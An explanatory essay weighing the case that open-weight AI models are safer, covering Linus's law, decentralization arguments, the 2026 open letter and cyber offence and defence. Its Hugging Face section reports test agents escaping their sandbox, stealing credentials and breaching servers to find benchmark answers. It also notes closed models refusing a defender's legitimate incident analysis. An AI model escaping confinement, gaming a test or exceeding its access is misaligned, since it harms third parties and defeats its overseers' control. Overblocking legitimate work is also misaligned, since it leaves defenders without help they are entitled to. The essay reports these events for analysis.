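# "Many eyes" and decentralization: the argument that open AI is safer AI

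## What the argument says and where it comes from

Supporters of open AI models hold that publishing a model, so that anyone can download and run it, makes AI safer. They argue that outsiders can find a published model's flaws and help fix them, and that a few companies or governments can less easily control a technology that many people hold. The first reason comes from open-source software, whose programmers have long argued that public code is more secure than secret code. The second is a political argument about concentrated power that is much older than computing. Opponents answer that nobody can take back a published model, and that this matters more as models become able to help with serious crimes. Both sides have argued their case before the US Senate and in open letters, and since the summer of 2026 more than two hundred technology companies and organizations have endorsed the supporters'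 case.

### Terms

Weights are the numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. During training, the developer adjusts billions of them until the model's output fits its training material. Whoever has the weights can run the model and change it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though usually not its training data or code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so others can use the model only through a service run by the developer or its partners. When Meta released a new generation of its Llama models in July 2024, Time wrote that companies selling access to closed models can monitor what customers do and bar bad actors, whereas Llama runs on the user's own machines.

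Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes. Developers use safety fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model further, either to add to that safety training or to counteract it.

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond the risk from existing models and tools. Suppose a new model gives a fraudster good advice on writing phishing emails. If older downloadable models give equally good advice, the new release adds little marginal risk, however harmful the advice is.

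People on both sides use "open-weight" and "open source" interchangeably, but they mean different things. Source code is text that programmers write and other programmers can read, whereas a model's weights come from training, and a person who looks through them sees only numbers. The training data and training code come closer to being the model's source, and most developers of open-weight models don't release them. An open-source licence also lets people use the software for any purpose, while some developers publish weights with conditions attached. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason'* recalled that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, refused the label to Llama 2 in 2023 because Meta restricted its use. The distinction matters to the argument because its best-known maxim is about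 source code.

### Linus's law and its transfer to AI

That maxim is Linus's law. Eric Raymond, an American programmer, published it in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, a 1997 essay that became a book in 1999. The essay drew on the history of Linux, the operating system that Linus Torvalds started and volunteers around the world helped to write. The chapter *Release Early, Release Often* gives a formal version of the law, which says that with enough testers and co-developers, almost every problem will be diagnosed quickly and the fix will be obvious to someone. The better-known informal version omits the "almost": "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The discussion of public scrutiny covers whether Raymond's explanation of how the law works applies to neural networks.

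Venture capitalists brought the idea to the US Senate in late 2023, when Senator Chuck Schumer was holding closed meetings on AI policy. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, submitted a written statement for the meeting of 6 December. In *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, Casado (2023) wrote that open source does for programs what peer review does for scientific papers: "Thousands, if not millions, of eyes pore over each line". He argued that flaws in closed systems, by contrast, might go undiscovered for long periods. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, submitted nearly the same passage to the Senate that autumn.

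Casado wrote the passage about software and applied it to AI without arguing that it carries over. A model's weights have no lines to pore over in the sense he meant, and he cited no case of outsiders finding and repairing a flaw in a published model. His second reason, which does not depend on the comparison with code, was that if regulation leaves AI to a few large corporations, they could use it to influence society or even revise the historical record. He argued that open models would keep the technology out of the hands of "an exclusive elite".

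A more cautious version had appeared that October in Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which eventually collected more than 1,800 signatures. The signatories accepted that people can abuse openly available models or deploy them badly, but said the same is true of proprietary technology and that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". They also warned that hasty regulation of the wrong kind can concentrate power. They included the security expert Bruce Schneier, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. The signatories said they held different views on how developers should manage and release open models, so the statement is weak evidence that any of them would support releasing a particular model.

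Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, went further in an essay that accompanied the Llama release of July 2024. As Time reported, he distinguished unintentional harm from deliberate misuse. He argued that openness reduces unintentional harm because more people can inspect and improve a transparent system, and "historically, open-source software has been more secure for this reason". He argued that governments and large institutions can use their own AI to hold criminals in check because they have more computing power, provided that everyone has access to models of a similar generation. Zuckerberg added that keeping American models closed would not keep them from China, since most technology companies cannot protect their weights from a capable spy service. He was open about his commercial motive, which was to avoid depending on a rival's platform as Meta had depended on Apple's. He returned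 to the subject in an essay of August 2026.

### LeCun and the accelerationists

LeCun has made the case longer than almost anyone, and his emphasis has shifted. In September 2023, he testified for Meta before the Senate Intelligence Committee that open sourcing lets more people test advanced models and identify vulnerabilities, which an open community can then fix in public view (LeCun 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*). He also said it does not follow "that every model can or should be open sourced", a qualification that later advocates often leave out.

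He has since left Meta. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) gives his current position as executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up that works on AI systems that model the physical world. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) provides a transcript of his speech at the United Nations' Open Source Week in June 2026. LeCun's main concern was that people will soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants. He argued that no assistant can be free of bias, so cultural diversity and democracy will suffer if a handful of American and Chinese companies supply them all. Societies need many assistants, he said, for the same reason they need many newspapers. He hardly mentioned bug-finding. He proposed Project Tapestry, in which countries and institutions would train a shared open model together, exchanging only the model's learned numbers and not their data.

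In the same speech LeCun called the dangers of cyberattack and biological weapons "very widely overstated" and compared limits on access to AI with limits on the printing press in the fifteenth century. A few months later he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Much of his case depends on these low estimates of risk. Someone who shared his fears about democracy but thought the biological danger was real could reasonably reach a different conclusion about releasing a powerful model.

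A related argument comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology, and AI above all, to advance as fast as possible. Two of its founders, writing as Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), set out its principles in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argued that competition among many independent actors finds useful things better than top-down control does, and that a hierarchy is fragile because corruption at its head spreads to the whole. They did not mention open source, but Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who wrote as Beff Jezos, later made that connection.

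In December 2023, Guillaume Verdon told the podcaster Lex Fridman that "one of the biggest existential risks" is AI power in very few hands, especially if large companies and the government hold it together (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He wanted to keep open models close behind the best closed ones so that no leader could get far ahead. He also named the hardware supply as a weak point, because Nvidia dominates chip design and single companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands control crucial steps in manufacturing. This concentration weakens the case that publishing weights is enough to spread power. In 2026 he told the physicist Steve Hsu that open source is "not perfect" but is still a mechanism for spreading AI power. He thought a wide gap in capability was dangerous because the stronger party could predict the weaker one and so dominate it.

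Others object to concentrated power even when the people who hold it behave well. Konwinski (2026) granted in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that many leaders of the big laboratories are thoughtful and serious, but wrote that "good intentions are not a governance system". He objected that these companies had come to treat decisions about access to the most advanced AI as theirs to make.

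### The open letter of July 2026

The fullest current statement of the argument is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. It appeared while the Trump administration was debating what to do about Chinese open-weight models, which had improved quickly and become popular. Most of the letter is about economics: cheaper access, more competition, and customers who do not depend on a single supplier. Two of its ten paragraphs are about safety.

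The signatories argued in those two paragraphs that closed models are not safe merely because they are closed, since intruders can breach them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They said that relying on a few such models creates single points of failure, and that open weights let a broad community examine a model's behaviour, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They also argued that because attackers already use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect and rehearse attacks.

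The signatories also conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Once a developer has released the weights, it no longer controls them, and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". The signatories still held that prohibition is the wrong response. The only misuse they discussed was cyberattack, where a defender can plausibly use the same tool as the attacker. They did not mention biological weapons, where it is much less obvious that a defender could do so. Their wording was more careful than Casado's. He had called the open-source world "inherently secure", while they wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety and that transparency "can be" more secure than obscurity.

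Twenty-five companies and organizations signed the letter at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and Andreessen Horowitz. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), published the next day, listed 32 signatories, including OpenAI, and Google joined over the same weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the total at 235 by 2 August. A later copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* has about 270 names, including Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic never signed, and published its own position three days after the letter.

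Many of the signatories stand to gain from open weights, Nvidia most plainly. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* pointed out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that needs its chips. Companies that depend on selling closed models have the opposite interest, since plentiful free alternatives could reduce the margins of OpenAI and Anthropic just as both prepare to go public. OpenAI still signed, which shows that commercial interest does not entirely determine a company's position.

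### The argument in seven premises

These texts differ in tone and in what they emphasize, but together they contain a single argument. The claim about scrutiny needs three premises:

1. Enough competent outsiders will examine a published model.
2. They can understand what they see well enough to identify flaws and devise fixes.
3. The fixes reach the copies that people actually use.

The claim about decentralization needs three more:

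4. Control of advanced AI by a few companies or governments is a major danger.
5. Releasing weights really spreads power beyond those few.
6. Power spread in this way checks misuse.

Neither claim supports a release until somebody has weighed it against the cost:

7. The gains from scrutiny and decentralization outweigh the cost of a step that nobody can undo.

Scrutiny improves safety only if all of the argument's premises hold to a fair degree. A flaw that outsiders find and understand remains dangerous if the fix never reaches the people running the model. The signatories' concession is relevant here because a developer who cannot trace modified copies cannot easily repair them. The case for decentralization does not depend on these premises. Verdon could grant that no outsider will ever find a bug in a published model and still favour publishing it.

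Zuckerberg gave the fullest explanation of how widespread access might restrain misuse. He argues that governments and large institutions keep criminals in check because they have far more computing power. This is in tension with the rest of the case for decentralization, because it makes the safety of open weights depend on computing power remaining concentrated. Verdon regards concentration in the hardware supply as a danger in itself.

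The final premise can hold for one model and fail for another. The gains depend on how many people study a given model and how much power it confers. They have to be weighed against the model's marginal risk, which may be close to zero for a small model that resembles a dozen others and large for the first downloadable model with a dangerous new ability. LeCun acknowledged this in 2023, when he told the Senate that not every model should be open. Nvidia, announcing an industry alliance for open models three days after the letter, wrote that the world needs closed models as well. Advocates who accept this have to say which models should be open and which should not, and the letter's signatories did not do so.

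## Public scrutiny: can outsiders find and fix a model's flaws?

### How many eyes find a bug

Raymond based his law on how Torvalds ran Linux in the early 1990s. Torvalds released new versions constantly, sometimes more than one a day, and treated his users as fellow developers. In *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond reasoned that more users find more bugs because each stresses the program in a different way. One person runs into a fault, another works out its cause, and a coordinator merges the fix into the next official release. Raymond had first written that every problem would be transparent to somebody. Torvalds objected that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and added that "finding it is the bigger challenge".

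Raymond also stated the law as "Debugging is parallelizable." Adding programmers to a project usually delays it because they have to coordinate with one another, and n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. People hunting for bugs need to talk only to the project's core developers, typically one to three people, so hundreds can search at once without coordinating with one another.

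Readable source code is essential to this process. In a later addition to *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (2002) observed that users who cannot see the code report only symptoms and leave out details the developer needs. A user who can see it may report a boundary error on a particular line, which the developer can often fix after a quick look. A subtle bug can have several symptoms and many possible paths back to the cause, and nobody knows beforehand which path is easy. Many people trying different paths at once will probably solve such a bug sooner than a few experts trying them in turn.

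A simple formula shows how much adding reviewers could help. Suppose n reviewers work independently and each has a probability p of finding a particular flaw. All of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.001, that chance is 0.1% with one reviewer, 63% with 1,000 and 99.3% with 5,000.

These figures depend on several assumptions. Here n is the number of people who actually look, so if 5,000 people download a program and ten of them examine the faulty part, the chance of finding the flaw is 1%. Reviewers with the same training and tools also tend to miss the same things. If one flaw in five is of a kind that none of them can recognize, they will never find more than 80% of the flaws, however many of them there are. If attackers make up 50 of 1,000 equally able searchers, they will be the first to find one flaw in twenty.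 A discovery also protects only the users who install the fix, and everyone else is left with a flaw that is now public.

### The record in software

Heartbleed, a flaw that researchers found in 2014, showed several of these failures at once. It affected OpenSSL, a free library that many websites use to encrypt their connections, and it let attackers extract passwords and encryption keys. Speakers at the congress of the CCC, a German hackers' association, cited estimates that it exposed between 22% and 55% of encrypted websites. They described the flaw as simple to understand, yet it had been in public code for two years. Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, said of the big open-source failures of 2014 that "the eyeballs weren't really looking". Attacks began 21.5 hours after the disclosure, according to Dumitraș (2014), whose team tracked the response. Most of the popular sites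 patched their servers quickly, but three weeks later more than 73% of their vulnerable certificates, the files that prove a site's identity, had still not been reissued.

Unlike Heartbleed, which was an accident, the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program, was a deliberate attack on the open development process. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu software packages used the program, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Yet its maintainer, Lasse Collin, ran it as an unpaid hobby (*On the critical path to implant backdoors*, 2024). *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) traces the attack to late 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan began to contribute useful patches. At least one other account put pressure on Collin, and Jia Tan became a co-maintainer. In July 2023 Jia Tan changed the settings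 of an outside testing service so that it tested less of the code, and early in 2024 added the backdoor. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) counted only eight malicious changes among many ordinary ones.

The first infected version came out on 24 February 2024, and a public warning followed about five weeks later. That is much faster than two years, but Fedora, a version of Linux, had already shipped the infected code. Jia Tan had hidden the malicious code in binary test files. People cannot read these files the way they read source code, and they cannot read any of a model's weights that way either.

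Statistical studies of Linus's law have produced conflicting results. Meneely and Williams (2009) compared the change history of the Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 kernel, the core of that operating system, with its known vulnerabilities. Files that nine or more developers had changed were sixteen times more likely to contain a vulnerability than other files, according to the summary in *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* (2022). This is weak evidence against the law, because people who edit a file can add bugs as well as find them, and difficult files probably have both more editors and more bugs.

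Amit and Feitelson (2020), in *The Corrective Commit Probability Code Quality Metric*, found some support for the law. They estimated the share of each project's changes that were bug fixes and compared popular projects with less popular ones from the same six organizations, including Google, Facebook and Apache. The share was 12% to 44% higher in the popular projects. They thought it unlikely that these organizations held their best-known projects to a lower standard, so they concluded that larger communities had found more of the bugs. However, the comparison covered only 38 popular projects, and in the rest of the paper they treat a high share of fixes as a sign of poor code.

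Robert Glass called the law a fallacy in *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* (2003). He cited research on code reviews in which reviewers beyond the first two to four found new bugs at a much lower rate. The formula predicts this for easy bugs. If four reviewers each have an even chance of spotting a bug, at least one of them will catch it 94% of the time. Raymond's argument is mainly about hard bugs, for which extra reviewers help more, but only if they look at the code in different ways.

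### What AI bug-finding changed in 2026

The best recent evidence is *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026), which used the Linux kernel's public records to measure how often code of a given age needed fixing. The rate barely changed from 2018 to 2025, then began to rise around the start of 2026. By the third quarter, developers were fixing code more than six months old at about three times the earlier rate, after a correction for better record-keeping. The increase was greatest for the oldest code, and it was larger in the core of the kernel, which people review and test most heavily, than in drivers for particular devices.

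People must have become better at finding flaws in code written years ago, because the code itself has not become worse. Beale calls the evidence that AI is responsible strong but circumstantial. Contributors declared AI assistance in about 30% of the fixes to older code, and the number of fixes from first-time contributors rose from 258 in the last quarter of 2025 to 3,149 in the third quarter of 2026.

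This is a mixed result for Linus's law. Reviewers had missed thousands of bugs for years in what may be the most closely examined open code in the world. But when many more people gained the means to look, they found many more bugs, and most of the newcomers were the kind of self-selected outsiders Raymond had relied on. However, the owner of secret code can run the same AI tools on it, so the surge in bugs found does not by itself show that openness is safer.

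AI has also made Torvalds's remark about finding and understanding bugs look dated. The blog Open Source Security argued in April 2026 that finding a vulnerability is now the easy part, while reporting it, coordinating with other projects and publishing a fix remain slow human work. Its author expected many exhausted volunteers to quit. The Linux kernel's developers have coped so far, but they show signs of strain. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, the number of fixes to older code tripled, and the share with a recorded test fell from 12% to 7%.

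### Weights are not code

Like a program's users, a model's users test it in different ways, and they can do so without its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model whose weights nobody outside the company had, and outside evaluators found that it had become excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then withdrew the update and returned users to an earlier version (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

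Open weights let outsiders run a model without the developer's filters, record its internal activity, and change some of the weights to see what happens. Outsiders can also repeat an experiment on the same model years later, which customers of a closed model cannot do once the developer retires it.

Understanding a flaw is much harder than finding it, because testers can't trace it to a line of code. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of a model that overuses the word "delve". The habit may come from formal Nigerian English in the training data, but outsiders who have only the weights can do little more than guess. With the training data, they could at least check how often the word appears and in whose writing.

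Flaws in a model are also hard to repair. A programmer can read a proposed change to the Linux kernel before accepting it, and the median security fix alters seven lines. Fine-tuning may alter billions of numbers, and a reviewer can judge the result only by testing the model's behaviour. Nobel and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot confidently offer an improvement if they cannot predict its effects, and that they would have to update even a small repair whenever the developer released a new model. A business that finds a deep flaw in an open-weight model may therefore have to ask the developer for help, as it would with a closed one.

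Outsiders can fine-tune a model to correct a fault and publish the improved version. But nobody merges these improvements into a single official version, as Linux's maintainers do, and nobody can push a fix to copies already in use. Raymond's account depends on a coordinator and a stream of new releases, and with open weights only the original developer can provide both.

### The "black box" claim

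Critics call AI models black boxes because nobody can explain how they reach their conclusions. In a December 2023 statement to the Senate, Casado said that the industry had "now solved this problem" and that open models could therefore be trusted. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had made the same claim a month earlier in a letter to President Biden signed by Marc Andreessen, Yann LeCun and the programmer John Carmack, among others. The firm also made the claim to the UK Parliament.

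The claim was false. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team on interpretability (the attempt to read a model's internal workings), called it "massively against the scientific consensus". Casado later took it back, according to *Lies and deception* (2024), by Garrison Lovely and a co-author. Carmack said he had not proofread the letter and the statement was "clearly incorrect", but he did not much care about the issue. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book warning of catastrophe from AI, reports that its writers knew of no attempt to correct the record with either government.

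The retraction matters to the argument for open AI as well as to the firm's reputation. If researchers could read a model's weights as programmers read code, the case for public scrutiny of software would apply to AI almost unchanged.

In 2025, researchers were still far from understanding how AI models work. That January, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), including staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth*). Closed developers have their own weights and training data, so if they do not understand their models, publishing the weights alone will not make the models clear to everyone else.

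### What outsiders have learned from open weights

Outsiders have nevertheless traced particular faults. In late 2024 Transluce, an independent laboratory, used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to study why models said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers had recorded which texts most strongly activated each neuron in the model and trained another AI model to summarize the results in English. When they asked Llama the question, some of the most active neurons were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. The number 9.11 comes after 9.9 when both are read as dates or verses. When the researchers suppressed those neurons, the model answered correctly.

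This is close to what Raymond described, since people outside Meta found the cause of an error and removed it. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, applauds the demonstration but points out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. The demonstration also corrected only one mistake in one small model, and it didn't change the copies people were using.

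Larger open models let researchers test whether such methods work on systems closer to the state of the art. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier, and cite work by the interpretability company Goodfire and by Zhou and colleagues. They also review experiments showing that further training, even on harmless material, can bring out harmful behaviour in models that had behaved fairly safely. A business that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could easily miss this danger if it tested only the original model.

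Researchers did not always need open weights for that last finding. Some used services that let customers fine-tune a closed model on the developer's computers. So the question is how much of this research a developer could allow without publishing the model.

### Vetted access to closed models

Developers could give approved researchers access to a closed model. At the least, researchers could prompt the model without its usual filters. They could also fine-tune it through a service, or examine its weights on computers that the developer controls. OpenMined's *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, from the same series of meetings that Casado addressed, described a broad consensus that external parties need to verify the safety of AI systems.

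Asking a model questions may not be enough to find its flaws. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could escape detection before release. Evaluators who can look inside the model or train it further have ways to check whether it behaves well only during tests. But a developer might be reluctant to give them such deep access because it exposes the weights to theft.

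With such access, a small group could match a large crowd. Twenty specialists who each have a 5% chance of finding a flaw will find it 64% of the time, about as often as the 1,000 reviewers with a 0.1% chance each. If the developer allowed it, the specialists could also work with the training data. Once they found a flaw, the developer could repair the model for all its customers at once. Vetted access could therefore improve safety at least as much as publication for flaws that a known group of experts is well equipped to find.

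Vetted access would help less with flaws that nobody thought to look for. Raymond valued self-selected contributors because people who care enough to investigate a problem often bring something the core team lacks. Under vetted access, the developer usually chooses the researchers, and it may prefer those who resemble its own staff or are unlikely to embarrass it. Nobel and colleagues note that companies often keep their internal test results to themselves. To get the benefits of public scrutiny without publishing its weights, a developer would have to let someone else select the researchers and let those researchers publish their findings.

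## Decentralization: does wide access balance power and help defenders?

### Zuckerberg's case for a balance of power

Even if vetted researchers found every flaw in a closed model, its developer would still decide who could use it and for what. Mark Zuckerberg thinks this kind of control is the greater danger. On 10 August 2026 he published Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, the most developed version of the decentralization argument. He argued that no single superintelligence, meaning an AI beyond human ability, could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict and it would have to favour some over others. He concluded that safety has to come from a balance of power, in which many people and companies have AI systems with different goals that check one another.

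He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. Similarly, he said, one person with a superintelligence for cybersecurity could break into almost any system, but if everyone had it, the same AI would help repair weaknesses everywhere. He concluded that "the most dangerous scenario" is one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves, whatever their reasons, because no other system could check those models.

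The lawyer example works because a trial is fairly symmetrical. Both sides know about the case in advance and have time to prepare. Even so, access to the same model would not give them equal lawyers. Zuckerberg would offer everyone a free version and auction extra computing power, so a rich litigant could pay for far more work on the case.

The scenario he considers most dangerous is an argument against secrecy. A laboratory could avoid that scenario by selling everyone access to its best model, without publishing any weights. Much of his own plan works this way, since Meta would run personal assistants for billions of people and publish the weights of "some" models.

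Meta has changed course on publishing weights twice since Zuckerberg's 2024 essay in favour of it. Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to* that Zuckerberg expected superintelligence to raise new safety concerns and wanted Meta to be more selective about releases. In August 2026 Meta announced that it was opening the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and would open a version of its foundational model, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg*. Zuckerberg also gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. These reversals show how much his argument relies on the choices of a few companies, though they don't refute it. A company can withhold its next model, even though people can keep the ones it has already published.

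### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

Controlling AI takes a model's weights, computing power to run it, data to train models, and the ability to build its successor. Publishing a model gives everyone the weights and usually little else.

The weights do give users real independence. Users can run the model privately and adapt it, and the developer cannot change or withdraw it, as the UK's AI Security Institute acknowledged in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A small country that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer or the developer's government decides. Open models also put pressure on prices. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* put the best open model three points behind the best closed one on a general index, at 60% of the price.

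Computing power is harder to spread. Ergo, the top-ranked American open-weight model in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), has about 1.1 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill more than a terabyte of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people would have to rent the hardware from a cloud company, which could refuse them. An organization with a thousand times as much hardware can also run a thousand times as many copies of the same model.

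Outsiders rarely get the training data either. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases disclosed enough about its training data to meet the standard definition of open source, so others can run these models but not replicate them.

The ability to train the next model matters most for the balance of power. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalled why he had objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open. In 2016, he and other critics expected AI to consist of algorithms that anyone could copy and use to become a leading laboratory. Today, he wrote, people with an open-weights model "can use it but not improve upon it". This slightly overstates the limit, because people can fine-tune a published model for particular tasks and use its output to train other models. But neither lets an ordinary user build a more capable successor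 to the best models.

Zuckerberg conceded that a self-improving AI might learn to get a hundred times more intelligence from each gigawatt of computing power. A system running on a fraction of the world's computers could then become more powerful than everyone else combined, and publishing an earlier model's weights would not restore the balance. He hoped that several laboratories would reach self-improvement at about the same time, and that Meta and like-minded companies would build enough computing power to keep up while reserving most of it for their users. The balance of power at the stage he fears most would therefore depend on a few very large companies checking one another.

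Open weights offer similarly limited protection against a political seizure of power. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, police and officials willing to obey, and AI systems that could do their jobs would remove that need. Citizens with their own models could still organize, check official claims and get advice that the regime did not control, but they would not control the government's data centres or weapons. Open weights protect people better against censorship and dependence on a supplier than against an opponent with far more hardware.

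### When equal access favours defenders

Zuckerberg's cybersecurity example depends on how quickly people repair their systems. If one company maintains a program and can update every copy, AI helps a great deal, because the company can find a flaw and fix it everywhere before an attacker with the same model looks for it. Large web services and browsers come close to this. Their owners can also search new code for flaws before releasing it, when attackers cannot yet see it.

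An organization with many separate systems is in a weaker position, because an attacker may need only one way in. Suppose it has 100 systems, each with an independent 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If AI helps the defenders halve the risk for each system, that chance falls only to 39%. To bring it below 10%, they have to reduce each system's risk to about 0.1%. This calculation somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage, since an intruder who breaks into an unimportant machine still has to reach a valuable one, and the defenders may notice on the way.

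Speeding up both sides can also leave users worse off. Suppose attackers need 20 days to exploit a newly announced flaw and users need 30 days to install the fix, so users are exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the users' time to 15, the exposure grows to 14 days. Hospitals and factories often have to test an update or stop equipment before installing it, and some old devices no longer receive updates.

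In a 2025 assessment, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on cyberattacks, forecast that by 2027 AI would increase the number of attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes. In November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, acknowledged that AI was speeding up repairs but warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents because attackers could now exploit long-neglected flaws on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

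Zuckerberg may still be right that superintelligence will eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure, which would leave attackers far fewer flaws to find. But until then, attackers will have the new tools while much of the old code is still running.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Zuckerberg cited a recent example of open models helping defenders. In July 2026, AI agents, later found to be OpenAI's models, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

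OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a test called ExploitGym. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to see the models' full abilities. OpenAI (2026) identified two of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. The agents had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through an internal service called Artifactory. On 8 July they began to exploit an unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test.

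OpenAI described what followed in a later technical report. On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on a message board that the agents had improvised inside Artifactory. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers return some of their own files, including credentials for the company's internal systems. By 13 July agents had run code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. The unreleased research model did most of this.

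Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it was using AI to sort through its security alerts. To find out what the intruder had done, staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried closed models run by other companies. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) identified these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

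The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They finished in hours, though such work usually takes days, and did it without sending attack data or stolen credentials outside the company. Nobody at the company knew yet who was responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

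This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a capable model they can use immediately, without a provider's permission. It also suggests they don't always need the best model, since GLM-5.2 was months behind the leading closed ones. But Zuckerberg exaggerated when he wrote that Hugging Face had relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities. The company described using GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack, and added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

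Closed developers can solve part of the problem by giving vetted defenders versions of their models that refuse less. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. The security company PromptArmor pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic run these programmes but often limit them to some of their models, and it was unsure whether the programmes would have solved Hugging Face's problem. A company that joined in advance could avoid the refusals, but it would still have to send sensitive logs to an outside provider. An open model avoids that, but attackers have the same access to it.

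The attack supports both sides. A leading laboratory's secret model did most of the damage, and other companies had no chance to prepare for it, which is close to the scenario Zuckerberg fears. But the models attacked while their safeguards were off, and anyone who downloads a model can run it in much the same condition. If OpenAI had published the research model, many more people could have used it this way.

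### Attackers with open models

Criminals are already using open models. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software that lets AI agents find and exploit weaknesses in a network. It was designed for security teams to test their own defences. The NCSC said that attacks had become cheaper largely because people could combine this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorized access to closed models.

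The NCSC also said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents try so many things that defenders can easily detect them, at least for now. But David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the agency, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on automated defences.

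These findings fit the prediction that attackers gain first where owners are slow to repair their systems, but they do not show how much open weights helped the attackers. Martin gave no figures for how many attackers used open models, and without them some could have switched to resold access or to the jailbroken models sold on underground markets, which Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) described in July. Providers can at least close resold accounts when they discover them.

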